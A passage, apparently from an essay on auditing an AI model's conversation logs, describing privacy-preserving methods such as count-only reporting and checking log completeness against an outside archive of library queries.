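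Logs also contain far more private material than the shared chats did, and their users never chose to publish it. Researchers may not need to read the conversations. They could give the company a written rule for identifying the labour framing and receive only daily counts. An independent auditor could check a sample of the coding on the company's premises. Rare framings would need extra care, because a daily count of one might identify the person who asked.

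Researchers could trust the company's logs more if they could check them against an outside archive. The company might leave out awkward conversations or have lost some of its records, and researchers who saw only the logs could not tell. But if several libraries had asked the assistant about the insurer 60 times in March, those 60 exchanges should appear in the logs with the same text and times. The libraries would not tell the company which accounts they had used until it had finalized the set of records for the study. If the logs contained only 45 of the exchanges, researchers would know that the records were incomplete, so failing to find the labour framing in them would not show that no user had received it.
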